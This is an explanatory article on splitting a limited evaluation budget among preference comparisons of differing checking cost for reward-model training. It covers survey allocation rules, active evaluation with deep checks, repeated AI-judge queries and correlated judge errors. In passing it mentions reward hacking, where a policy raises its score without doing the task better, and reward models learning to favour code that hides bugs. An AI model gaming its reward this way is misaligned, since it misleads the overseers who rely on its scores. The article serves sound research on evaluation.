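# Allocating evaluator effort across comparisons that differ in how much they cost to check

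## What is being rationed, and how much does it cost to check a comparison?

Developers often train large language models on comparisons. A comparison is a judgment about which of two outputs for the same task is better, such as two answers to a question or two patches (small changes to a program's code) meant to fix the same fault. The evaluator that makes this judgment may be a crowd worker, an expert, another AI model or a program such as a test suite. Some comparisons take a few seconds, while others take an expert more than an hour. A developer who needs hundreds of thousands of judgments cannot pay for an hour of expert time on each one.

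Allocating evaluator effort means deciding which comparisons to check carefully. Statisticians faced a version of this problem when they divided survey budgets among groups that cost different amounts to interview, and researchers in crowdsourcing and active learning (methods for choosing which examples to label next) have faced it since. In AI training, the evaluators' verdicts also set the target for the next round of training, so the model can learn to make an error that a hurried evaluator let through.

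### How a verdict becomes a reward

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then learns to imitate example answers written by people. Comparisons come next, partly because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. The survey's running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chat models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to confirm with a recent source. The evaluator prefers the Ramaphosa answer, and the dataset gains one record containing the question, the winning answer and the losing answer.

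Such a record gives an order but no score, and the later stages of training need scores. The Bradley-Terry model supplies them. It assumes that every output has a hidden reward r, and that an evaluator's choice between outputs A and B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds of preferring A equals r(A) − r(B). Equal rewards give even odds, a difference of 1 gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The formula dates from 1952 and is still commonly used. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models with it alone, and the best of them led seven public benchmarks when it appeared.

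A reward model is trained on comparisons to score outputs. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that produces a single number. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible under the formula. In the simplest case, this is logistic regression on the differences between the two outputs' features. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a question would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

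A verdict causes a larger adjustment when the reward model gave it a lower probability. Suppose the model gives the better output a 95% chance of being preferred. A correct verdict increases the reward difference between the two outputs with a strength of one minus that probability, or 0.05. A mistaken verdict reduces the difference with a strength of 0.95, nineteen times as much. Because the model scores outputs by their features, the mistake also changes the scores of other outputs that share those features. The formula doesn't account for how the evaluator reached the verdict, so a ten-second glance counts as much as a two-hour test unless the developer adds weights.

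In the last stage the developer trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a source of outputs, to score well with the reward model. The usual objective is

maximise: average reward − τ × KL(policy, reference)

The reference is the model before this stage, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from it. The constant τ sets the weight of the penalty for that movement. Reward models are imperfect, so without the penalty the policy may engage in reward hacking, raising its score without doing the task better. For some tasks, developers get the reward from a checker instead of a reward model, for instance by running unit tests on code or comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one.

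### What a check costs

Evaluators can make a quick judgment, by reading or skimming the outputs or using a simple automatic test, or a deep check, by running the outputs, testing them, looking up their claims or working through them. The verification cost of a comparison is the time, money or computation needed to reach a reliable verdict. In published timings, some comparisons take several hundred times as long as others.

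Matters of taste and ordinary chat are among the comparisons that take the least effort to check. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a handful of viewers chose between paintings. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators each judged 100 items for helpfulness and 100 for harmlessness. They took about one minute per item, or about six in total when they also explained their reasoning aloud afterwards. Longer material takes longer even when evaluators only choose A or B, as annotators found in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) when they compared two long responses to deliberately hard queries.

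Comparisons of professional work take even more effort to check. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts in each occupation read the request and its reference files, then rank unlabelled pieces of work. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) asked three engineers to compare pairs of evaluation suites, each a plan plus code for testing an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools). The instructions allowed 15 to 20 minutes for studying the agent and 20 to 30 minutes for each suite. For *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,530 comparisons of legal work from practising lawyers.

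| Study | What evaluators compared | Time per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* | Paintings | 10.7 seconds (mean) |
| *PERSONAJUDGE* | Chat replies | 56 to 57 seconds (mean) |
| Yang and colleagues | Legal work products | 1.92 minutes (median) |
| Liu and colleagues (Skywork) | Mixed chat, factual and code pairs | 10 seconds to 5 minutes (range) |
| *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* | Long answers to hard queries | 7 minutes (mean) |
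| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professional deliverables | Over an hour (mean) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Evaluation suites for AI agents | 68 minutes (mean) |

The legal study's figure of 1.92 minutes is for choosing between two outputs. Scoring one output against a list of criteria took a median of 4.73 minutes, so ranking a pair that way would take two scores and more than nine minutes. The lawyers also saw the same three outputs in all three pairings, so reading done for one comparison carried over to the next. A similar effect probably occurs in GDPval. The first time an expert graded a given task, it took 109 minutes on average, roughly a quarter of the 404 minutes an expert would need to do the task from scratch, and cost about $86 in wages.

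The Skywork range of 10 seconds to 5 minutes depends as much on the protocol as on the material. Liu and colleagues required annotators to use a search engine for factual claims and to have a language model run any code, and they discarded pairs that an annotator could not decide. Under these rules, fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 verdicts a week, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per verdict. The upper end of the time range would likely have been higher without the tools or with the undecidable pairs left in.

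The time a comparison takes is also a poor guide to its price. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers at large firms at $1,000 an hour and that of the other lawyers at $125. At those rates a two-minute comparison costs $32 or $4, while a Skywork pair cost at most 70 cents and may have taken longer. The Skywork team found language models more efficient and more reliable than its human annotators on mathematics and code, where few annotators had the expertise to judge every problem. The cost of checking therefore depends on the evaluator as well as the comparison, and it falls as automatic evaluators improve.

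### Cost, difficulty and ambiguity

It is tempting to treat an expensive comparison as a hard one, and a hard one as a matter of opinion. These are three separate properties:

- Verification cost is what a reliable verdict takes.
- Difficulty is how often a quick judgment is wrong, meaning that it differs from what a deep check would find.
- Ambiguity is how often careful evaluators still disagree after each has checked properly.

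A search settles the question about the South African president in seconds. The question can still be difficult, since an evaluator who last followed South African politics in 2016 would confidently pick Zuma. It has almost no ambiguity, because nobody who looks up the answer will dispute it. A choice between two paintings is just as quick to check but thoroughly ambiguous, because viewers would still disagree after an hour of study.

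A comparison between two code patches can take a long time to check without being hard to judge. Suppose that one patch corrupts a file, but only when two users save at the same moment. Finding this out may take an hour of testing. Most people who skim the patches will miss it, but everyone who sees the test result will agree. Now suppose instead that one patch edits the wrong file. Building and testing both versions would take the same hour, but it would add very little because a skim would nearly always give the right answer. The case for a deep check is strongest when a quick judgment is likely to be wrong and careful evaluators would agree on the answer, not simply when checking takes a long time.

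Comparisons that take equally long to check can differ in how ambiguous they are. They took about an hour in both GDPval and the agent-evaluation study, but the evaluators agreed to very different degrees. Experts in GDPval agreed 71% of the time. Agreement here is 1 minus the gap between two graders' scores, with each verdict scored as 1, 0.5 (a tie) or 0, so a tie against a win counts as half an agreement, and two graders tossing coins would reach 50%. In the agent-evaluation study, pairs of annotators agreed on 97.3% of judgments, averaged over five aspects of quality. They agreed less often on the overall winner, which was disputed in 8 of the 40 cases. If one annotator out of three dissented each time, pairs agreed on the winner about 87% of the time.

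Part of that gap comes from the material being compared. Zhou and colleagues gave their annotators two hours of training and written rules for breaking ties, and one of the two systems won about 80% of the comparisons, so in many pairs one output was clearly better. GDPval's experts weighed style, format and relevance along with accuracy, and the best models came close to the human professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues found higher agreement on the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. Ambiguity depends partly on how close the two outputs are in quality, and it can rise as models improve even if the tasks stay the same.

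Agreement rates alone cannot show how much disagreement comes from ambiguity and how much from error. The GDPval experts disagreed with each other 29% of the time. Some of that must be honest difference of opinion, and some may be one expert missing a miscalculation that the other caught. The same uncertainty applies to the benchmark's automated grader, which is built on GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only five points below the experts' own 71%, but it agreed with them less on the output of OpenAI's stronger models. This suggests a bias in one direction that the average does not show.

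Measuring how difficult a comparison is requires a stand-in for the right answer. In the legal study, the researchers created one by prompting a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write each document at three levels of quality. The lawyers picked the version meant to be better in 66.9% of comparisons, but that version was also the longer one in 99.3% of those pairs. The researchers therefore regenerated the weaker versions at greater length and had twelve of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again. Preference for the version meant to be best fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. This evidence suggests that two-minute comparisons of legal documents are often wrong, though the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis, in which case some of the reversals were correct.

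The Skywork data offer a second estimate. Liu and colleagues had people without AI tools rejudge pairs that already had verified labels. Their verdicts matched the labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. The 19% mismatch on objective pairs is a fair rough measure of difficulty, since most of those pairs have a right answer. The 24% mismatch on subjective pairs reflects both error and differences in taste. Some pairs would remain ambiguous however much effort went into checking them, such as when a user had asked something vague and both replies asked for clarification in slightly different words.

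The Bradley-Terry model does not distinguish comparisons that are hard to check from comparisons between outputs of nearly equal quality. Suppose evaluators skim two patches and split 60 to 40. The patches may be nearly equal in quality, or one may have a serious bug that four in ten evaluators missed. The model fits a reward difference of 0.41 in both cases.

### Three decisions and a worked case

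A developer with a limited budget has to decide which comparisons to have judged, how many judgments to collect on each, and how thorough each judgment should be, from a skim to a full test. Collecting several judgments on the same comparison is called redundancy.

Suppose a team has far more comparisons than it can judge. Four-fifths are pairs of short chat answers, which take 1 minute to judge properly. One-fifth are pairs of code patches, which take 60 minutes to check deeply or 1 minute to skim. The team has 6,000 minutes (100 hours). The chat figure matches the timings in *PERSONAJUDGE*, and the hour for a patch is in line with the expert studies. The one-fifth share is a round number. In the Skywork pool, coding and debugging made up about a third of the pairs, many of which take much less than an hour to check.

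Here are four ways to spend the 6,000 minutes while keeping chat and code in their natural proportions:

| Plan | Chat pairs judged | Patch pairs skimmed | Patch pairs checked deeply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge everything properly, once | about 375 | 0 | about 93 |
| Spend one minute on everything | 4,800 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Collect three one-minute judgments of everything | 1,600 | 400 | 0 |
| Spend one minute on everything, then check some patches deeply | 2,400 | 600 | 50 of the 600 |

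Judging everything properly takes an average of 12.8 minutes per comparison (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 60), and the patches, a fifth of the stream, take up 94% of that time. Spending one minute on everything covers almost thirteen times as many comparisons, but the reward model then learns about code entirely from skims, and the team has no way of knowing how many of them were wrong. The mixed plan halves that coverage to make room for 50 deep checks, which are enough to estimate roughly how often the skims fail but correct only a small part of the 600 patch comparisons. To choose among these plans, the team needs to know more than the checking times, especially how often a skim picks the worse patch and whether the team can tell beforehand which comparisons a skim will get wrong.

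## How should a fixed budget be split when some checks cost more than others?

The simplest version of this problem is estimating an average, as when the team in the worked case wants to know how often model A beats model B across its whole stream of chat and patch comparisons. Survey statisticians solved it decades ago, and their solution shows how much weight to give each group's checking cost.

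### The classical rule

Let W be a group's share of the stream, c the cost of one check in that group, and s the standard deviation of its verdicts. A verdict counts as 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins, so a group in which A wins a fraction q of the time has s = √(q(1 − q)). This is 0.5 for evenly matched models, 0.3 when A wins 90% of the time, and 0 when A always wins. The team deeply checks n random comparisons in each group, works out A's win rate there, and averages the groups' rates using the shares W as weights. The variance of this estimate is its average squared distance from the true win rate:

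variance = sum over groups of W²s²/n

total cost = sum over groups of c·n

To find the best split, consider the last minute spent on each group. One more check lowers the variance by about W²s²/n², and a minute pays for 1/c of a check, so the gain per minute is W²s²/(c·n²). If this were higher for patches than for chat, the team could reduce the variance by moving a minute from chat to patches. At the best split the gains are equal, which requires

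n proportional to W·s/√c

Cochran (1977), in the standard survey textbook *Sampling Techniques*, proves this for costs that rise linearly with the number of checks. He uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that the variance multiplied by the money spent on checks is at least (sum of W·s·√c)², and that only this allocation reaches that minimum. The same proportions therefore suit a team with a fixed budget and a team that wants a given precision at the lowest cost. *Index-Assisted Stratified Sampling for Online Aggregation* (2026) applies the rule to reach a given precision in database queries, where random records take more work to fetch from some parts of the data than from others.

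The version without a cost term, n proportional to W·s, is called Neyman allocation after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. It assumes that an observation costs the same in every group, as Wright (2016) points out in *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms*.

The share W matters because an error in a large group's win rate moves the overall average more. The standard deviation matters because a group whose verdicts nearly always come out the same way needs few checks. Cochran estimates the total 1930 population of 64 American cities from a sample of 24. The 16 largest cities had almost ten times the variance of the other 48. A sample that ignored city size had a standard error of 2.37 million people. Choosing six of the 24 from the large cities, in proportion to their number, reduced this to 1.37 million, and choosing twelve reduced it to 1.04 million.

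The number of checks in a group should fall with the square root of the cost per check. If patches become four times as expensive to check, the team should halve the number it checks relative to chat, which still doubles its spending on patches relative to chat. Cutting the number of checks in full proportion to cost would be too much, because the variance from a group rises faster and faster as its sample shrinks.

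### The rule in the worked case

Suppose A wins 90% of the chat comparisons and 50% of the patch comparisons, so its overall win rate is 82%. Chat has a share (W) of 0.8 and a standard deviation (s) of 0.3, and each pair takes 1 minute (c) to check. Patches have a share of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and each pair takes 60 minutes. W·s/√c is 0.24 for chat and 0.0129 for patches, so the team should check about 18.6 chat pairs for every patch pair. In 6,000 minutes, the team can check 1,419 chat pairs and 76 patch pairs.

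| Checks in proportion to | Chat checks | Patch checks | Share of time on patches | Variance, compared with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W·s/√c | 1,419 | 76 | 76% | 1.00 |
| W/√c (ignores variability) | 2,043 | 66 | 66% | 1.05 |
| W (follows the stream) | 375 | 94 | 94% | 1.52 |
| W·s (ignores cost) | 231 | 96 | 96% | 2.06 |

Sampling in proportion to the stream gives 52% more variance than the best split. The standard error rises from 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, and the team would need about 9,100 minutes to get back to 1.3. The 18 extra patch checks take as much time as more than a thousand chat checks. Neyman's original rule does even worse because it moves effort towards the more variable group, where each check also takes sixty times as long.

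Ignoring variability adds little error by comparison. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that, when all checks cost the same, sampling in proportion to W minimises a bound on the error that holds however variable the groups are. With unequal costs, the same derivation leads to W/√c, which in this example gives only 5% more variance than the best split. Standard deviations of win rates are usually close together, because s falls below 0.3 only when a group is more lopsided than 90 to 10. Costs can differ by a factor of several hundred, so a team that knows only its costs can get most of the benefit of the best split.

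Estimating standard deviations from a small trial can do harm. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (2022) shows that in an experiment with two groups whose true standard deviations are close, an allocation based on noisy estimates is worse than an equal split.

Very small samples cause further problems. The formula rarely gives whole numbers, and according to *Optimum Allocation* (2025), a set of university lecture notes, it can assign a group fewer than the two checks needed to estimate its variance, or more checks than the group has members. In an example by Wright with a budget of $55 and three groups, one allocation procedure left a dollar unspent. Spending it on one more observation from the cheapest group reduced the variance by about 5%. With 76 patch checks, rounding makes almost no difference.

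The team also needs to weight the results by each type's share of the stream. Patches are a fifth of the stream but only about a twentieth of the checks, so the plain average of all 1,495 verdicts would be about 88%, six points too high.

### Adding quick judgments

In these plans, every patch comparison gets a deep check or nothing. The team could instead skim each patch comparison for a minute, as in the plan that spends one minute on everything. With 4,800 chat pairs and 1,200 skimmed patches, the standard error would be below half a point. But suppose evaluators who skim pick the wrong patch 10% of the time, always in model A's favour. Then A appears to win 60% of the patch comparisons instead of 50%, and the overall estimate is two points too high. More skims would reduce the standard error but not this bias.

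Deep checks on a random subset can correct this. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how many are worth buying. Let G be the quick judgment of a comparison and H the verdict a deep check would give. The team collects G for every comparison, then orders a deep check with probability π. Each comparison contributes

G + (H − G)/π if the team checks it deeply

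G if it does not

and the estimate is the average of these contributions. Dividing by π is a form of inverse-probability weighting: a comparison with a one-in-ten chance of a deep check stands in for ten like it.

Suppose a skim picks model A's patch (G = 1), a test would show that B's is better (H = 0), and the probability π of a deep check is 0.1. The comparison contributes 1 if there is no deep check and 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1 = −9 if there is. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, which is the correct verdict. The same holds for any G and H, because the correction H − G is divided by π and applied with probability π. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the quick judgments are, provided that every comparison has some chance of a deep check and that the choice of which to check depends only on what the team knows beforehand.

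Contributions like −9 add noise, though, and the noise grows as deep checks become rarer. For T comparisons,

variance = (1/T) × [Var(H) − M + average of (H − G)²/π]

where M is the average of (H − G)². When both verdicts are 0 or 1, M is simply the error rate of the quick judgments. The total cost is T times (c_G + c_H × average π), where c_G and c_H are the prices of a quick judgment and a deep check. A lower π lets the team cover more comparisons but makes each correction noisier.

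If π is the same for every comparison, the best value is

π = √[(c_G/c_H) × M/(Var(H) − M)]

The team should do deep checks more often when skims are less accurate, and less often when deep checks cost more relative to skims. In the worked case, a skim costs a sixtieth as much as a deep check, and Var(H) is 0.25 for patches. If skims are wrong 10% of the time, the best rate is to deep-check 10.5% of patches.

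This can be combined with the classical rule. Skims and corrections reduce the time needed to measure patches, so the team can shift some time to chat. The best plan has about 1,784 chat checks and 576 skimmed patches, 61 of which also get a deep check. Its variance is 37% lower than that of the best plan without skims. The mixed plan from the worked case, with 2,400 chat pairs, 600 skimmed patches and 50 deep checks, has a variance within 5% of the best plan's, so the exact numbers don't matter much as long as the team picks the 50 at random and applies the correction.

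### When the quick judgment is not worth buying

The optimal rate reaches 1, meaning every comparison gets a deep check, once M is at least c_H/(c_H + c_G) times Var(H). For patches, this happens at an error rate of 24.6%. Angelopoulos and colleagues count the quick judgment toward the budget even when every comparison also gets a deep check. If a team can skip the quick judgments altogether, deep-checking everything breaks even at a slightly lower error rate, about 23.4%.

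Skims that are right three times out of four are useless, even when two models are evenly matched. Verdicts then have a variance of 0.25, and corrections for a 25% error rate are just as noisy. Skims must be more accurate when one model usually wins. If A wins 90% of the time, a quick evaluator has to be wrong less than about 9% of the time to help, since always answering "A" would be wrong only 10% of the time.

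The error rates measured in earlier studies fall on both sides of the limit. People without AI tools disagreed with the Skywork labels on 19% of objective pairs. Judgments with that error rate would reduce the variance by about an eighth, given evenly matched models and the prices in the worked case. The lawyers' two-minute choices missed the version meant to be better about a third of the time, which would be above the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues relax the limit somewhat by multiplying G by a constant that they fit after collecting the data, so that poor quick judgments count for less.

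Lowering the cost of skims also has limited value. Even if they were free, random deep checks at a fixed rate would leave at least M/Var(H) of the original variance, which is 40% with a 10% error rate and evenly matched models. To get below this, the team needs more accurate skims or a better idea of where skims fail.

### Checking where the quick judgment is likely to be wrong

Let u(x) be the expected squared error of the quick judgment for a comparison x. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the best probability of a deep check is proportional to √u(x), up to a threshold above which the team should always do one. Below the threshold, a comparison with four times the expected squared error should get a deep check twice as often. This follows the same logic as the classical rule, with the uncertainty of the correction replacing s. The threshold has no closed formula, but a computer can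 find it by trying a range of values.

Suppose the team can sort patches into two equal piles, with skims wrong 2% of the time in one and 18% of the time in the other. The overall error rate is still 10%. The team should then deeply check about 5% of the easier pile and 14% of the harder one. For the same money, this reduces the variance of the patch estimate by 17% compared with deeply checking 10.5% of each. The gain is useful but modest, and it depends on sorting the patches correctly.

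The paper's simulations are consistent with this. The researchers generated artificial ratings and varied the cheap evaluator's accuracy, its price, and how unevenly its errors were spread. Choosing checks by u(x) was much better than using a fixed rate when errors were concentrated, but no better when they were equally likely everywhere. Gains shrank as the cheap evaluator became less accurate or more expensive. They were also harder to get with yes-or-no verdicts than with unbounded scores, because the error in a yes-or-no verdict is limited in size. When errors were concentrated, a cheap evaluator could be useful even if it was too inaccurate to help at a fixed rate.

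In a test on real comparisons, the researchers estimated GPT-4's win rate over Claude 2.1 from 1,073 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two models' answers. The expensive verdict was the majority of ten judgments by Gemini 1.5 Flash, five with the answers in each order. The cheap one was a win probability, G, from Gemma-3 4B, a much smaller model that they had trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. They set u(x) to G(1 − G), which is largest when the small model gives even odds, and chose the checking rates using comparisons between other models.

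To reach a typical error of 5 percentage points, the input-dependent method needed about 40% of the budget required when using expensive verdicts alone. When the researchers kept only the quarters of comparisons on which the small model was most and least certain, the method needed about 50% of the budget required with expensive verdicts alone, but had a clearer advantage over a fixed rate. Both evaluators were AI models, so these savings apply to predicting Gemini's verdicts, which may differ from those of a careful human.

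The savings were smaller when the team had no related data to learn from and had to spend 200 expensive verdicts on setting the rates. Results also depended on the task:

- On questions about whether an answer was correct and supported by its cited document, with human verdicts as the expensive option, both methods beat expensive verdicts alone, but choosing checks by estimated uncertainty added little to a fixed rate.
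- On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, both methods gave large savings and performed about equally well.
- On Seahorse, a set of human ratings of summaries, the automatic evaluator was poor and both methods gained little, even when the researchers supplied the true errors in advance.

On most of the other datasets, supplying the true errors made the input-dependent method much better, so the weak point was the estimate of u(x). Underestimating u(x) is especially harmful. If a skim looks so safe that its comparison has only a 1% chance of a deep check, and a deep check then shows the skim was wrong, that one comparison adds 100 to the sum or subtracts 100 from it. A fixed rate avoids this risk and needs only a rough idea of how accurate quick judgments are on average, so it is the better starting point for most teams.

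### Repeated queries to an AI judge

An AI judge can give the same answer a different score each time, because language models choose their words partly at random, so developers often ask the judge several times and average the scores. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) ask how to divide a fixed number of queries among many answers when some answers' scores vary much more than others'.

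The aim is to make the largest error on any single answer as small as possible. The uncertainty of an average score is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the judge's scores for that answer and n is the number of queries. Making σ²/n equal for all answers keeps the worst case small, so n should be proportional to σ². The classical rule makes n proportional to the standard deviation σ instead, because it minimises the error of one overall average. An answer whose scores have three times the standard deviation of another's gets three times as many queries under the classical rule and nine times as many under this one.

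If the variances are known, the ROBIN algorithm always queries the answer with the largest σ²/n, which is the variance of its scores divided by the number of times it has been queried. With high probability, ROBIN's largest error across the answers is provably at most about √(Σσ²/B), times a factor that grows slowly with the number of answers, where B is the total number of queries. The practical version, ROBIN-HOOD, first queries every answer the same number of times to estimate the variances. It then applies the same rule using deliberately high variance estimates, so that an answer whose first few scores happened to agree still gets more queries. Its error bound has the same form, with a larger constant and logarithmic factor.

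The team tested this on 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings for helpfulness, correctness, complexity and verbosity. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, rated each answer 30 times on each quality, and the algorithms drew from these stored ratings. With 50,000 queries, ROBIN-HOOD's largest error was 16% to 36% lower than an equal split's. For helpfulness scores from GPT-4.1 nano, the largest error was 0.265 with ROBIN-HOOD and 0.413 with an equal split, which still had an error of 0.291 after 100,000 queries.

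Saha and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that ROBIN-HOOD halves the number of queries. With 50,000 queries, it matched or beat an equal split with 100,000 in four of the eight combinations of model and quality. In the other four, its error was 6% to 22% higher. The result was also sensitive to the length of the opening round, which used about 20,000 queries, or 20 per answer. When the researchers cut this to about 11 per answer, the advantage over an equal split had almost disappeared by 50,000 queries. That budget averages 50 queries per answer, and few developers would ask a judge about the same answer that many times.

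### Several judges with different prices

An evaluator can choose which judge to use as well as how many queries to make. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, consider judges with known prices, each of which may be reliable on some answers and erratic on others. They assume that all the judges would give an answer the same average score over many queries, and differ only in price and in how much their scores vary.

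Under that assumption, each answer needs only the judge with the lowest price times variance, c·σ². A judge that costs ten times as much as another is worth using only if its variance is less than a tenth as large. Splitting an answer's budget between the judge with the lowest c·σ² and a worse one increases the error.

How to split the budget depends on which errors matter. The total squared error over all answers is smallest when the number of queries for each answer is proportional to σ/√c, as in the classical rule with equal shares. The largest error is smallest when the number of queries is proportional to σ², as in ROBIN. Lee and colleagues derive both rules from one formula, in which each answer's share of the budget is proportional to (c·σ²)^(p/(p + 2)). Setting p to 2 gives the first rule, and letting p grow without limit gives the second.

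Their algorithm, EST-IVWE, first queries every judge about every answer a fixed number of times to estimate the variances. It adds a margin to each estimated standard deviation, because a judge that happened to repeat itself would otherwise look perfectly reliable. It then picks a judge for each answer and uses the rest of the budget on new queries. The researchers prove that, as the budget grows, the main part of the error approaches what one could achieve knowing all the variances. They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

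These guarantees apply to very large budgets. The main simulation used 1,000 answers and ten judges with an average price of about 1 per query, and its smallest budget was 10 million, enough for roughly 10,000 queries per answer. EST-IVWE beat an equal split at every budget and came close to the known-variance result as the budget grew. In further simulations that varied the relation between price and reliability, the hardest case was when unreliable judges were cheap, as they often are in practice. The products c·σ² are then close together, so the algorithm needs more queries to identify the best judge.

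The experiment on real scores used much smaller budgets, with Llama-3-8B, GPT-4 and Qwen judging HelpSteer2 answers. EST-IVWE again did better than an equal split. However, all three judges had the same price, so the experiment did not test the trade-off between price and reliability. The researchers also kept only answers on which the judges' most common scores agreed, which removes many of the cases where one judge is consistently wrong. Even so, the error leveled off above zero, possibly because the judges' average scores still differed from the agreed ones.

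That is a serious limitation for a team checking patches, because if every AI judge overlooks the same bug, their scores may hardly vary, and both algorithms will treat the answer as easy and stop checking it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that if the judges are consistently biased, the true score can't be recovered without other information. Angelopoulos's method can correct such a bias because it includes some deep checks, but it corrects the average and leaves most of the individual verdicts unchanged.

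### An accurate average and a good reward model

All these methods minimise the error in an estimate, either a win rate or a set of scores. When the comparisons are used to train a reward model, the accuracy of individual labels matters too. Suppose skims pick the wrong patch 10% of the time, but half of the mistakes favour model A and half favour model B. The mistakes cancel in the win rate, so it is right even without deep checks. A reward model trained on the same skims still gets a wrong label for one comparison in ten, and if the mistakes follow a pattern, such as favouring tidy code that hides a bug, it can learn to reward such code.

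The classical rule can also misallocate effort when the comparisons will be used for training. If A wins every comparison in some group, s is zero and the rule assigns the group no checks, since its win rate is already certain. Those comparisons may still be useful for training because they show which features make A's outputs better. A hundred comparisons of nearly identical patches can all help to estimate a win rate more precisely, but after the first few they add little to a reward model's training.

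Angelopoulos and colleagues come closest to the training problem in an appendix, where they extend their estimator to fitting statistical models, including logistic regression, the simplest form of the Bradley-Terry reward model. The best probability of giving a comparison a deep check then depends on how likely the quick judgment is to be wrong and how strongly the comparison's features affect the fitted model. A comparison with unusual features should therefore get a deep check more often than a typical one with the same risk of error. They did not test this version in experiments, and the theory covers models much simpler than the large neural networks that developers use to score outputs.

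Even a well-fitted reward model is accurate mainly on outputs like those in its training comparisons. During training, the policy may start producing kinds of output that were rare in the original stream. A plan designed to estimate an average over that stream gives those outputs very little weight.

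## Is it better to repeat a quick judgment, judge more comparisons, or check a few deeply?

The team in the worked case could use an extra minute to skim a patch comparison again or to skim a new one. It could also save up sixty minutes for a deep check. The best choice depends largely on why skims go wrong.

### Majority votes and shared errors

Suppose evaluators who skim are right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, so that one evaluator's mistake doesn't help predict another's. A majority of three would then be right 78% of the time, which is the chance that all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). A majority of fifty-nine skims, which together take about as much effort as one deep check of a patch, would be right more than 99.9% of the time. If errors really were independent, the team would hardly need deep checks.

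Now suppose that one patch comparison in five contains a trap, such as a bug that appears only when two users save at once, and that everyone who skims that comparison picks the wrong patch. On the other comparisons, each skim is right 87.5% of the time and the mistakes are independent. A single skim is still right 70% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.875), but extra votes now help much less.

| Votes per comparison | Right, with independent errors | Right, if all fail together on 20% |
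|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | just under 80% |
| 59 | over 99.9% | 80% |

A shared error is a mistake that all quick evaluators tend to make on the same comparison. Here shared errors cap quick judgments at 80%, and only a different kind of check, such as running the patches, can exceed that.

The team can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether its evaluators make independent errors or fall into the same traps. If each skim is 70% accurate, two evaluators agree on 58% of comparisons when their errors are independent and on 82.5% when they share the traps. A team that saw 82.5% agreement and assumed independence would wrongly infer an accuracy of about 90% per skim. A unanimous vote of eleven is almost certainly right if errors are independent, but it is right only 48% of the time with the traps, because eleven evaluators seldom all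 get an ordinary comparison right but always all choose the wrong answer on a trap.

AI judges share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built ten judges from five small open models with two prompts each. They ran them on 1,133 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark in which the better answer is known. The average correlation ρ between two judges' errors was 0.21. They convert this into an effective number of independent votes:

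effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For ten judges this gives 3.5, and adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise it above 1/ρ, or about 5. The number measures how much averaging reduces noise, but it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 92% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, close to the 0.58 in the example with traps, so their three votes were worth 1.4 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 93% of the time on RewardBench. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a harder set of safety comparisons, it was right 68% of the time, below the judges' individual average of 71%.

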